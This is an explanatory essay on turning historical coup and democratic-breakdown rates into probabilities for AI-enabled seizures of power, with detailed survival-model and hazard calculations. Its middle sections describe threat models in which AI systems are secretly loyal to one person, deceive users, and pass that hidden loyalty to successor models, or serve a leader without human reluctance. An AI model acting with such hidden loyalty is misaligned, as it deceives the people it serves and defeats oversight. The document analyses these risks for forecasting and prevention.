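# Turning historical coup and democratic-breakdown rates into probabilities for a short transition to transformative AI

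## What is being forecast, and why do historical rates not answer it directly?

Political scientists have recorded coups and the collapse of democracies for decades, and they use these records to estimate how often they happen per country per year. Forecasters who study advanced AI instead want the probability that one person or a small group will use AI to seize control of a country during the few years when AI first becomes able to do the work of its soldiers, officials and engineers. Those years would fall early in a transition to *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society about as deeply as industrialisation did.

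The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), counts more than 490 failed and successful coups worldwide since 1950. The number of independent states rose from about 80 to nearly 200 in that time, which gives roughly 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) and about 40 attempts per thousand country-years. About half succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of rulers who come to power irregularly, gives 245 coup-related removals between 1950 and 2024, or about 20 per thousand country-years.

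Applying that second rate to the United States for five years gives a little under a 10 percent chance of a successful coup. This is far too high for a country that has never had one, since coups have clustered in countries that are at most partly democratic. Using only the American record gives a chance near zero, and neither calculation accounts for AI.

### The events and their definitions

An *annual hazard* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. The *cumulative hazard* is the sum of the annual hazards over a period. The probability that the event happens during that period is 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard), where e is about 2.718. In the example above, five years at 0.02 give a cumulative hazard of 0.10 and a probability of 9.5 percent.

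A *coup* is usually defined as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. The definition comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which compared fourteen earlier studies. It excludes a general advising a prime minister to resign, because that is legal, and a plot that the police uncover before anyone moves, because that is not overt. Powell and Thyne leave plots out partly because governments invent them to justify repression. Popular uprisings and foreign invasions are also excluded, because the perpetrators do not belong to the state. A coup is successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup that deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure, though Powell and Thyne consider the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

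Other researchers count different events. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, for example, includes thwarted conspiracies in its dataset. The standard list is also unfinished. When Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they warned of substantial revisions in the following weeks.

Powell and Thyne also struck 52 events from their candidate list because the sitting leader had carried them out. In an *incumbent takeover*, also called an "autocoup", "self-coup" or "executive coup", an elected or otherwise legal leader removes the limits on their own power. These takeovers seldom have a clear date. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, gave Venezuela as the best example. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades and an authoritarian state by 2020, but it is hard to say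 which day it changed. Datasets that count only coups leave this case out. It is included in measures of *democratic breakdown*, a country's fall below a dataset's threshold for democracy by any route, but these leave out coups in which one dictator replaces another.

An *AI-enabled coup*, a seizure of power by one person or a small group that advanced AI makes possible, does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), who give the fullest account of the idea in *AI-Enabled Coups*, think the most likely perpetrators are military officials, heads of state and the leaders of the projects that build the most advanced AI. Of these, only military officials clearly fit Powell and Thyne's definition. A president who used AI to remove the limits on the office would be carrying out an incumbent takeover. A company executive is not part of the state apparatus,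 and there is little precedent for a company seizing power. Davidson mentions the "banana republic" case, in which an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country, but he knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to take over a state.

Counts of events also leave out what happens afterwards. A coup whose junta gives up power after a year counts the same as one that installs a ruler nobody can ever remove. The second is a case of *entrenchment*, where a ruler's or group's hold on power becomes much harder to end than that of past regimes. Entrenchment can also happen without an overthrow. Davidson told AXRP that in China, an executive coup with AI might just cement the existing system.

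The forecast covers a window that opens when AI can replace enough of the people rulers and plotters have always needed, and closes when safeguards, rivals or a settled outcome end the opportunity to seize power.

### Why seizures of power have needed other people

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for the 80,000 Hours podcast, described the old constraint with the cliché that no person rules alone. Even Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes or hold the army's guns by himself.

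Coup plotters face the constraint even before they take power. Davidson follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to end up on the winning side. A small faction can therefore succeed by convincing the rest of the army that it has already won, which is why coup leaders head for the radio station. Plotters in Benin failed to do this in December 2025. Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, an article by a scholar who maintains a dataset of coups, describes how a dozen or so plotters broadcast from national television, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Then Nigerian jets and a regional force intervened, the undecided concluded that the loyalists would win, and no wider uprising followed.

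Plotters who seize power still have to govern a population that may turn against them. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. Rulers already in office also depend on subordinates, who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. They also cite soldiers who refused to help with coups and employees who exposed wrongdoing at their companies.

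### How AI could remove that need

Their central claim is that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence on human cooperation. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. No such systems existed when they wrote in April 2025, but they thought them likely enough within five or ten years to be worth planning for.

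One route is AI that is *singularly loyal* to an institution's leader, meaning that it carries out that person's orders without the reluctance a human subordinate might have. A head of state could openly argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and in an arms race the objectors might lose the argument. If similar systems also staffed the ministries and the wider economy, strikes and resignations would be much less effective.

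*Secret loyalty* is harder to detect. A system would appear to serve its users and the law while furthering the interests of one person, most plausibly an executive at the company that built it. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, one compromised generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including systems that an army eventually buys. Davidson and colleagues concede that the deception researchers had trained into AI systems by 2025 was basic and easy to discover, but they expect detection to become harder as fewer humans take part in development.

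The third danger is *exclusive access* to the strongest AI systems. A few executives or officials who had it could get the work of an enormous staff of planners, programmers and weapons designers without the risk of anyone on that staff going to the press, while their opponents and auditors had only weaker tools. They could also use the systems to work out how to get AI loyal to them into the government and the army, so the three dangers compound.

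The same substitution would continue after a seizure of power, when a new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped. Such allies have often brought down regimes, and the possibility of replacing them is the main reason Davidson and colleagues worry about entrenchment as well as the coup itself.

These arguments concern what would become feasible. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people in the relevant positions would want to seize power, and no rate can be derived without that. Davidson has also given reasons why the company route might fail: a real automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems, contractors might review the designs, and armed forces already guard against foreign infiltration. By contrast, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by a first-time contributor, argues that Claude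 Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws, shrinks the smallest group that could cause targeted political disruption. But disruption falls far short of holding a country, and the post gives no probability for it.

### Whether to start from the record at all

A reasonable argument for using historical rates is that detailed stories of catastrophe are easy to produce. Each added step makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. Five independent steps with a 60 percent chance each will all occur less than 8 percent of the time. A *base rate*, the frequency of similar events in the past, gives some protection against this because anyone can check it and it already reflects obstacles that a storyteller forgets. Mature democracies have hardly ever had a military coup since 1950, even though television, computers and the internet were all useful to would-be rulers. The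 inside view, which estimates the probability from the details of the scenario, has little to anchor it. Davidson calls his own 10 percent estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States "very made up".

Those who distrust the base rate think it measures how often plotters managed to win over enough people, so it stops being relevant once plotters no longer need to. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI could introduce new vulnerabilities into armed forces, so the absence of military coups from mature democracies might not last. In the United States, as he describes it, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another, so a president who wanted their help in a takeover would have little hope of getting it. If that loyalty explains the low rate, the rate is poor evidence about an army of machines.

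The disagreement is therefore about what has kept the rate low. One possible cause is the willingness of soldiers and officials to refuse orders. Others are wealth, independent courts, the habit of leaving office after losing an election, and a shortage of people who want to be dictators. AI might leave several of these other causes in place. The historical data cannot easily separate the causes, because every country in the data had a human army.

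Neither the argument from mechanism nor historical base rates are enough to produce a usable probability alone. The argument from mechanism indicates which way AI would shift the risk, but not by how much. Base rates give a number, but it varies widely with the countries chosen. Davidson notes that there were more than 200 successful coups in the later twentieth century, few of them in mature democracies. Multiplying a historical hazard by some factor for AI is workable for incumbent takeovers, which have many precedents. It fails for a company that seizes the state where it is based, because if the historical rate is zero, any multiple of it is also zero. That risk needs to be estimated separately and added to the rest.

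### What a conversion has to settle

To estimate the risk in the United States over five years, a forecaster must first choose a starting rate. This requires deciding whether to count coups, incumbent takeovers or breakdowns of every kind, and in which countries. The forecaster must then decide how much AI changes that rate. A *hazard multiplier* expresses the change as a factor applied to the historical annual hazard. For illustration, a hazard of 0.001 a year gives a probability of about 0.5 percent over five years, and a multiplier of 10 raises this to about 4.9 percent.

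The length of the window matters nearly as much. Extending it from five years to ten would raise the last figure to about 9.5 percent. Davidson and colleagues give some reasons to think safeguards could close the opportunity. For instance, no leader can alone rewrite the terms on which a company sells AI to the government, and many potential usurpers may be opportunists who would act only if they had a clear opening. A forecaster can use these reasons to shorten the window or lower the hazard within it, but should not count the same safeguard twice.

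These sums also assume that risk accumulates steadily over time. The opportunity to seize power might instead come only once, for example when a president gains command of an automated army. The probability would then be the chance that the person in that position tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If those chances are 10 percent and 50 percent, the result is 5 percent, whether the transition lasts six months or six years.

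## Which historical rate should the calculation start from?

Starting from the world's rate of successful coups gives a figure of about 2 percent a year, while starting from the American record gives one close to zero. This is the *reference-class problem*, which arises because every country belongs to many groups with different historical rates. There is no statistical way to decide which group is right. Narrowing the group to countries more like the United States makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer events to count, and eventually none.

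The world coup rate is the easiest candidate to reject, because many coups targeted dictators and the count omits incumbent takeovers. The rate of democratic breakdown avoids both problems. Boese-Schlosser, in *Democracy in Decline*, counts 54 collapses of democratic regimes between 1999 and 2023. If the world had roughly 90 democracies at any one time, the average democracy had about a 2.4 percent chance of collapsing each year. Switching from world coups to democratic breakdowns therefore hardly lowers the rate, because the added incumbent takeovers make up for the excluded coups against dictators. To get a much lower rate, a forecaster has to argue that the United States is unlike the average democracy.

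### A survival model for rich, old democracies

Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, made that argument with numbers. Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the years in which each country counted as a democracy, noted whether it fell below the threshold that year, and fitted a *survival model*, the kind of model that medical researchers use for the time until a patient dies. He chose the Weibull form, in which the annual hazard of a democracy that has lasted t years is

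h(t) = p · t^(p−1) · e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the country's characteristics and the b's are the weights that fit the record best. p determines whether the hazard rises or falls with age when nothing else changes. The characteristics Treisman uses include income per head, economic growth, years of democratic experience, earlier breakdowns, the previous year's democracy score and how democratic the country's neighbours are.

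He ran the model on several definitions of democracy, of which four matter here:

- Polity, a project of the Center for Systemic Peace in Virginia, scores countries from −10 to +10 and treats 6 or more as democratic.
- V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based in Gothenburg, combines the judgments of thousands of country experts and sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies and two kinds of autocracy.
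- Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation, has rated countries "free", "partly free" or "not free" since 1972.
- The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records only whether a country has particular electoral institutions, such as competitive elections.

In the estimates from the Polity data, each extra percentage point of growth multiplies the hazard by 0.92, each earlier breakdown multiplies it by 4.35, and doubling income cuts it by about a third. A country with the American income of $55,000 per head would therefore have roughly a third of the hazard of an otherwise identical country at $10,000. This is a smaller benefit than the phrase "rich democracies do not fail" suggests, so much of the low American figure must come from other characteristics, above all two centuries of democratic experience with no recorded breakdown.

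Using his latest data, mostly from 2018 to 2020, Treisman estimated the annual hazard for the United States at 0.0004 on Polity, 0.0007 on V-Dem, 0.006 on Freedom House and 0.0000002 on the Lexical Index.

| What the rate counts | Annual hazard | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts, all countries since 1950 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Successful coups, all countries since 1950 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Breakdown of the average democracy, 1999–2023 | 0.024 | 42 |
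| US loses Freedom House's "free" status | 0.006 | 170 |
| US falls below V-Dem's threshold for democracy | 0.0007 | 1,400 |
| US falls below Polity's threshold | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
| US falls below the Lexical Index's threshold | 0.0000002 | 5,000,000 |

Treisman compared the Polity figure with the hazards of democracies that did fail. Germany in 1932, the year before Hitler became chancellor, had 115 times the American hazard, and Chile in 1972, the year before Pinochet's coup, had 234 times. By this model, the safest democracy ever to break down was Greece in 1949, with a hazard of 0.0021, nearly five times the American one. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise the country's hazard to Chile's level.

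These ratios are less reassuring as probabilities. Chile's hazard in 1972 was only 0.11, and Germany's in 1932 was about 0.05, so a forecaster using the model that year would have given German democracy about a 95 percent chance of lasting another year. The model ranked countries by risk fairly well when he tested it on later years, but a low hazard is weak evidence about a danger that the model's inputs do not measure.

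The ratios also depend on the specification. When Treisman dropped the statistically insignificant variables, the American hazard rose slightly to 0.0005, while Germany's multiple fell to 62 and Chile's to 154. His earlier run on data up to 2016, described in Good Authority, gave a hazard below 1 in 3,000 and multiples of 78 and 203. The American hazard on Polity stayed between about 0.0003 and 0.0005 throughout.

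All these numbers predate the version that Treisman published in 2023. According to *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, that version still finds an extremely low rate of breakdown for countries like the United States. Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited* reports that he maintained this view in a talk that November but acknowledged that the quality of American democracy could well erode.

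### Why four definitions differ by a factor of 30,000

Part of the gap is real, because the four datasets record different events. A country leaves Freedom House's "free" category if its civil liberties deteriorate enough, even if it still holds competitive elections. Treisman's list of Freedom House failures includes Malta in 1983, Estonia in 1992 and Montenegro in 2015, none of which appears as a failure on Polity or the Lexical Index. Because Freedom House counts milder events, which happen more often, its hazard should be higher.

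The datasets also cover different periods. The Freedom House ratings start in 1972, while the Polity data go back to the early nineteenth century. V-Dem counts the United States as a democracy only from 1921, after women had won the vote. American democracy is therefore 218 years old in the Polity model and 98 in the V-Dem model. The estimates for earlier years show how much age matters. On Polity, the American hazard reached 1 in 25 at several points around the Civil War and in the Gilded Age. On V-Dem, it reached 1 in 8 in the 1930s, when the country counted as a young democracy and was in a depression.

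Neither of these differences can explain the figure of one in five million, which comes from extrapolation. Leaving aside foreign occupation, no democracy in Treisman's data had failed at an income above about $26,000 per head or after more than 52 years, and the United States is far past both limits. Its estimated hazard comes from extending a curve fitted to younger and poorer countries, so a small change in the curve's slope changes the estimate greatly.

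The Lexical Index model seems to have a worse problem. Its multiplier for democratic experience is 0.000000000000049, against 0.078 on Polity and 0.64 on Freedom House. No plausible social process has an effect of that size. This is probably because experience enters the equation twice, once as a characteristic and once through t, so that an enormous protective effect in one place offsets an enormous harmful one in the other. The net effect for any single country is then close to arbitrary. A forecaster should therefore drop the Lexical Index figure, which narrows the range to a factor of 15.

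Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and he gives no margins of error for the American hazards. A blog analysis, Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, suggests how wide they could be. In its data, every democracy that reached the age of 50 was still a democracy ten years later, yet the 95 percent confidence interval allowed a chance of failure of up to 14 percent. That corresponds to an annual hazard of about 0.015, nearly forty times the Polity figure. The bound is too loose, as the blog partly acknowledges, because the method treats democracies aged 50 and 51 as unrelated. But Treisman's much smaller numbers come from assuming a smooth curve, and there are few old democracies to check it against.

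### Are wealth and age what protects a democracy?

Political scientists have announced income thresholds for democratic survival before. In 1997 Przeworski and a colleague found that no democracy had failed at an income above $6,055 per head, Argentina's level in 1975, the year before its coup. Treisman's limit was $22,000 in the earlier run and $26,000 in the 2021 paper, after Hungary had stopped qualifying as a democracy on two of his measures. (The 1997 figure is in different prices, so it can't be compared directly with Treisman's.) Each limit was the income of the richest democracy that had failed so far, so it would rise whenever a richer one failed.

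The deeper worry is that income and the age of the constitution are proxies for whatever protects democracy. Treisman set out to forecast breakdowns and says he has not settled what causes them. In his data, state capacity is so closely correlated with income (0.86) that the model can barely separate their effects. This hardly matters for ordinary forecasting, because a proxy predicts well as long as it stays correlated with the real cause, but it matters a great deal if that correlation breaks. One explanation he cites for why development protects democracy is that educated, connected citizens can watch their leaders and resist a seizure of power. If that is the cause, a technology that weakens resistance could remove the protection without changing American income or the age of the constitution, and the model's estimate would stay the same.

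Others doubt the proxies even without new technology. Lieberman and Mettler (2023), in *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context*, name four threats that can weaken a democracy: polarisation, conflict over who belongs to the political community, high and rising inequality, and the growth of executive power. They think American democracy has often been fragile. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) similarly argues that theories grounded in history would have pointed to the danger to American democracy in particular. Treisman's model directly covers only one of the four threats. He looked for a usable measure of polarisation and gave up, partly because V-Dem's measure rated the United States in 2020 as more polarised than Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide.

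Stokes finds that inequality matters to democratic erosion, while national wealth and the age of a democracy matter much less. Treisman found no link between inequality and breakdown. Both can be right, because erosion and breakdown are different events. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, found that democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. A rich democracy could therefore be about as likely as a poor one to start eroding but much less likely to break down. A forecaster should start from the breakdown rate when estimating the chance of a seizure of power, and treat erosion as a reason to adjust it.

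### How the raters classify the United States now

One of the datasets Treisman used has since recorded a democratic breakdown in the United States, which his model gave a 1 in 2,500 chance per year. The Center for Systemic Peace lowered the country to +5 on the Polity scale at the end of 2020, one point below the threshold for democracy, and raised it to +8 for 2021. It then cut the score to 0 as of 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, and declared that the country was no longer a democracy. Its separate list of coups records 6 January 2021 as an attempted coup and 20 January 2025 as a successful one.

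Treisman objected to Polity's 2020 downgrade of the United States, which rated constraints on the American executive below those in Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe. Polity cited a purge of disloyal officials among its reasons, but it had kept the American score for executive constraints at the maximum during the loyalty investigations of 1947 to 1956, when about 2,700 federal employees lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. Treisman also pointed out that state officials and the courts had stopped the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. He conceded that the coding might be right and that a very rare event had occurred.

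The 2025 coding is open to similar doubts. It gives the United States the lowest possible rating for limits on the executive, "unlimited executive authority", and the notice links the change to a July 2024 Supreme Court ruling on presidential immunity. Boese-Schlosser records that the project's director announced the new score on 12 February 2025, about three weeks into the administration. The project had also lost its US government funding in 2020. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* leaves Polity out of its charts because the project no longer provides annual updates. Powell and Thyne would not count the successful coup of 2025 either, since they exclude takeovers by a sitting leader.

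Other raters agree on the direction but do not record a breakdown. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), reclassified the United States from a liberal to an electoral democracy, the first time in over 50 years that it had lost the higher status. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the lowest since 1965 according to Pew Research Center. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in a single year, while the electoral components of the index stayed stable "for now". Freedom House lowered the country's score from 84 to 81 out of 100 but still rates it free. The Economist Intelligence Unit gave it 7.65 out of 10 and classes it as a "flawed democracy", as it has since 2016.

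Surveys of experts give a harsher picture. Morris, in *Experts now rate the U.S. as a "mixed" or "illiberal" democracy*, reports an average rating of 54 for the U.S. on a scale from 0 (a dictatorship) to 100 (an ideal democracy), between the scores experts gave Israel (49) and Mexico (60) in April 2025. *Global Challenges to Democracy* notes that experts' standards may shift over time, so a falling score may partly reflect stricter judging. V-Dem also relies on experts, but only a very sudden change in their standards could fully explain a fall of 0.18 in one year.

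V-Dem's reclassification still matters for Treisman's model. He ran a version for the loss of liberal democracy. As of 2021, the richest country to have lost that status was Poland, with an income of $25,000 per head, and the longest-standing liberal democracy to have lost it was Portugal, after 44 years. The United States has now lost it at more than twice Poland's income and after more than 50 years. On this one measure, wealth and age have failed to protect a country at levels where they always had before.

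Treisman has become more cautious but has not reversed his position. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (2024), he still held that alarm about backsliding exceeded what the objective evidence supported. In an interview with Gultasli during Trump's second term, *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, he said it was too early to judge the United States and gave no new hazard rate. He saw considerable resistance from American institutions, though less than he had hoped for, and found Congress docile. He also thinks no indicator can show, while a decline is under way, whether it is a passing cycle or a lasting change.

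### Which hazard applies after a recorded breakdown?

The right number depends on which coding a forecaster accepts.

Someone who relies on V-Dem or Freedom House ratings can still use a breakdown hazard, but should update the inputs. In Treisman's V-Dem model, a fall of 0.1 in the previous year's electoral democracy score multiplies the hazard by about 3.6, which would raise it from 0.0007 to roughly 0.0026. This example illustrates how sensitive the hazard is to the score. The true correction may be smaller, because the electoral score has fallen less than the liberal one.

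According to the Polity record for 2020 and 2021, the country's democracy broke down and then recovered. Applying the factor of 4.35 for one earlier breakdown raises the hazard of another from 0.0004 to 0.0017. That is probably still too low, because a restored democracy also loses some or all of the reduction in hazard that came with its long unbroken run. Kaufman, in a paper also titled *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, adds that few if any countries recovering from backsliding have regained their earlier level of democracy.

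If we accept the 2025 downgrade, the breakdown hazard no longer applies, because the United States would already have stopped being a democracy. The relevant rates are then how often rulers of half-democratic countries make their power permanent, how often others overthrow them, and how often democracy returns. Coups have clustered in such countries, so the world's successful-coup rate of 0.02, which earlier looked absurd for the United States, becomes a reasonable placeholder. The event that forecasters of AI-enabled coups worry about would still lie ahead, because even a Polity score of 0 does not mean that one person holds power that nobody can remove.

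The coding also affects how far to trust the low figures. At 0.0004 a year, the chance of any breakdown in the seven years from 2019 to 2025 was about 0.3 percent. If a forecaster began with 95 percent confidence in that hazard and gave the other 5 percent to a hazard of 0.02, and a breakdown really did occur in those years, confidence in the low figure should fall to about 29 percent. A forecaster who thinks Polity miscoded both years has no reason to change that confidence because of the coding. For anyone in between, most of the average hazard comes from the possibility that the coding is right, because even a 10 percent weight on a hazard of 0.02 contributes 0.002 a year, five times the original Polity estimate.

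For the United States in late 2026, 0.0004 and 0.0007 are best treated as low starting values, because they describe the country as it was rated before most of the decline. The Freedom House figure of 0.006 is too high because it measures a milder event than a seizure of power, but it depends less on the assumption that two centuries of democratic experience make a country nearly immune to breakdown. The corrected Polity and V-Dem figures of about 0.002 to 0.003 fall between these values. Starting at 0.02 requires accepting either that the United States has already ceased to be a democracy or that AI will cancel whatever has set it apart from the average country.

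## How does an annual rate become a probability over several years?

A democracy lasts five years only if it survives each one, so its chance of lasting is the product of the five yearly survival chances. In *Hazard and Survival*, Downey (2024) does the same calculation for a tumour with a 2 percent chance of turning malignant each year. The chance that it is still benign is 98 percent after one year, 96.04 percent (0.98 × 0.98) after two, and about 82 percent after ten. Each year removes 2 percent of the remaining probability, so the yearly drop shrinks slightly even though the annual risk stays the same.

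For a constant annual hazard h, the chance of surviving T years is therefore (1 − h)^T. This treats each year as a single draw, but a coup can happen on any day. If we cut every year into n slices with a hazard of h/n each, the chance of survival becomes (1 − h/n)^(nT), which approaches e^(−hT) as the slices get thinner. The probability of the event is the remainder:

P = 1 − e^(−hT)

The two versions differ slightly because one starts from a yearly probability and the other from a rate, which is the number of events divided by the time at risk. *Core Conversions*, a guide for medical modellers, gives the example of a drug trial with 3.36 major bleeds per 100 patient-years. The probability that a patient bleeds within a year is 3.30 percent, because those who bleed early are no longer at risk of a first bleed. A yearly probability p converts back to a rate of −ln(1 − p). The difference is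 negligible below 1 percent a year, but it grows when a multiplier raises the hazard.

When the hazard varies from year to year, no single h fits the formula, and the lecture *Rates & Probabilities* warns that the simple conversions then stop working. The fix is to put the cumulative hazard H, the sum of the yearly hazards, in place of hT:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Suppose the annual hazard is 0.006 for two years and AI then raises it tenfold for three years. The cumulative hazard H is 0.012 + 0.18 = 0.192, and the probability is 17.5 percent. The order of the years does not affect the total.

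### The United States over five years

As a reference case, the table shows five-year probabilities for the United States at Treisman's three usable hazards. The last column shows the probabilities if the hazard were 50 times higher, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Annual hazard | Sum over five years | Probability | Probability at 50 times the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 (Polity) | 0.002 | 0.20% | 9.5% |
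| 0.0007 (V-Dem) | 0.0035 | 0.35% | 16% |
| 0.006 (Freedom House) | 0.03 | 3.0% | 78% |

The world rate of coup attempts, 0.04 a year, gives 18 percent over five years.

Adding the annual rates over five years would have given 20 percent for the world rate. That sum is the expected number of coup attempts, which counts a country twice if it has two, while the probability we want is the chance of at least one. Adding is accurate enough for the United States without a multiplier, where a rate of 0.006 a year gives 3.00 percent instead of 2.96. Addition overstates the probability by about 5 percent of its value when the sum is 0.1, and by more as the sum grows. At 0.04 a year, it gives a 100 percent chance of a coup attempt after 25 years, when the real probability is 63 percent.

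Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, use compounding to question the common view that Taiwan became a democracy because it grew rich. If its dictatorship had faced a 2 percent chance of falling each year for reasons unrelated to development, it would still have had about a 50 percent chance of being gone by 1995. They also calculate expected lifetimes as 1/h, where h is the annual hazard. Democracies with incomes under $1,000 per head failed at a rate of 0.125 a year, which implies an expected life of eight years, though only about a third would last that long at a constant hazard. The same formula, applied to the Polity hazard, gives American democracy an expected life of 2,500 years. That figure should not be read as a prediction, because it assumes that the hazard never changes.

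A check on African coups suggests that the formula works well. A pseudonymous participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative, efosong, was estimating the chance of a successful coup somewhere in Africa in the six months from late September 2024. Powell and Thyne's data contained 104 successful African coups since 1960, or about 0.8 per half-year, which the formula converts to a probability of 55 percent. efosong counted the six-month periods since 1960 and found that 53 percent had a successful coup. But the share was 29 percent in the 2010s and 85 percent in the 2020s up to that point, so the main source of error is the choice of hazard.

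### Why a multiplier must act on the hazard

The multiplier of 50 has to act on the annual hazard, because multiplying the five-year probability of 3.0 percent by 50 gives about 150 percent, which is impossible. Fifty times the hazard of 0.006 is 0.3 a year, which adds up to 1.5 over five years and gives a probability of 78 percent. At a rate this high, the difference between rates and probabilities matters. A rate of 0.3 a year corresponds to a 26 percent chance in any one year, and treating it as a 30 percent chance would give 83 percent over five years.

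If a forecaster has only a probability for the whole period, the same correction can be made directly. Multiplying the hazard by m raises the chance of survival to the power m:

new P = 1 − (1 − old P)^m

*Probability/rate conversion functions*, a page in the manual for TreeAge's decision-modelling software, describes a built-in function that applies a hazard ratio to a probability. It also warns against simply multiplying or dividing a probability when the period changes. An annual probability of 50 percent corresponds to a monthly probability of 5.6 percent, whereas dividing by twelve would give 4.2 percent.

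Saying that AI makes a takeover "ten times as likely" could mean that it multiplies either the annual hazard or the five-year probability by ten. For the Freedom House figure, multiplying the hazard raises the five-year probability to 26 percent, while multiplying the probability directly raises it to 30 percent. At the lower Polity hazard, both readings give about 2 percent.

### What to do when nothing has happened yet

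Some groups of countries have no recorded breakdowns, so their historical hazard is zero. A group with a real risk of breakdown could have the same record after a short run of luck, so it makes more sense to estimate the highest hazard at which that record would not be surprising.

If the annual hazard is h, the chance of no events in n country-years is e^(−hn). This falls to 5 percent when hn is about 3, so any hazard above 3/n would have produced at least one event more than 95 percent of the time. Statisticians call this 3/n limit the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disaster in a particular operation, provided they have more than 30 cases to go on.

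Przeworski and Limongi studied 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years with incomes above $6,055 per head (in 1985 prices), and none fell, while 39 of the 69 democracies in poorer countries did. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the annual breakdown rate for the rich group is 3/736, or 0.0041, which is about 2.0 percent over five years.

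That limit is ten times the Polity hazard for the United States. Establishing a hazard as low as 0.0004 from counting alone would take about 7,500 country-years without a breakdown, but Treisman's Polity model had only 3,656 country-years for all democracies, rich and poor. Much of the lower figures' precision must therefore come from the model's assumptions. The American record alone is weaker evidence still. About 237 years since 1789 without a successful coup, by Powell and Thyne's definition, are consistent with a hazard of up to 1.3 percent a year, or 6 percent over five years.

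The 2 percent limit is also a little too low, because Przeworski and Limongi drew the line at the income of the richest democracy that had failed. In their table, lowering the line by $55, to $6,000, adds Argentina's breakdown. That makes one failure in 740 years and raises the upper limit to 3.2 percent over five years. Treisman lists later breakdowns in Turkey, Malaysia and Hungary, each on at least one measure of democracy, above the line where Przeworski and Limongi wrote that democracies "could expect to last forever". All three countries had incomes of $19,000 or more, and the old line would be somewhere around $13,000 in his prices.

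A more serious problem for forecasts about AI is that the 736 country-years come from only about 40 calendar years. If the danger is a shock that would hit every rich democracy at once, the record contains about 40 trials rather than 736, and the rule of three allows a hazard of up to 7.5 percent a year, or 31 percent over five years. A year also counts as a trial only if the event could have happened in it. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to take over a state, but that is weak evidence about a company with an automated army, since no company has had one.

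The rule of three gives an upper limit, so it should not be used as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits compounds the pessimism. A forecaster who multiplies the highest plausible hazard by the highest plausible multiplier and the longest plausible window gets a result far less likely than any of the three inputs.

For a best guess, we can start with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each hazard seemed before looking at the record. The Gamma distribution is convenient because its two parameters, a and b, act like a events already seen in b years. After k events in n years, the average hazard is (a + k)/(b + n), and the probability over the next T years is

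P = 1 − ((b + n)/(b + n + T))^(a + k)

When k is zero, the numerator is just a, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of a. A common prior that assumes very little, a = ½ and b = 0, gives rich democracies an average hazard of 0.0007 per year, or a 0.34 percent probability over five years. This happens to match the V-Dem figure closely.

We could instead expect rich democracies to resemble poorer ones, which failed at a rate of about 0.045 a year in the same data. A weak version of that prior (a = 1, b = 22) gives 0.66 percent. A stronger version (a = 5, b = 112) gives 2.9 percent, but it implied only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of 736 years without a failure, so the record is good evidence against it. A more reasonable starting probability for a rich democracy about which we know nothing else is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 percent, before any allowance for AI or recent American decline.

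### Averaging over an uncertain hazard

So far each calculation has ended with one hazard, but forecasters seldom have good reason to trust a single number. The correct procedure is to convert each plausible hazard into a probability and then average the probabilities, weighted by how plausible each hazard is. Averaging the hazards first and converting once always gives a probability at least as high, because each further increase in the hazard adds less to the probability.

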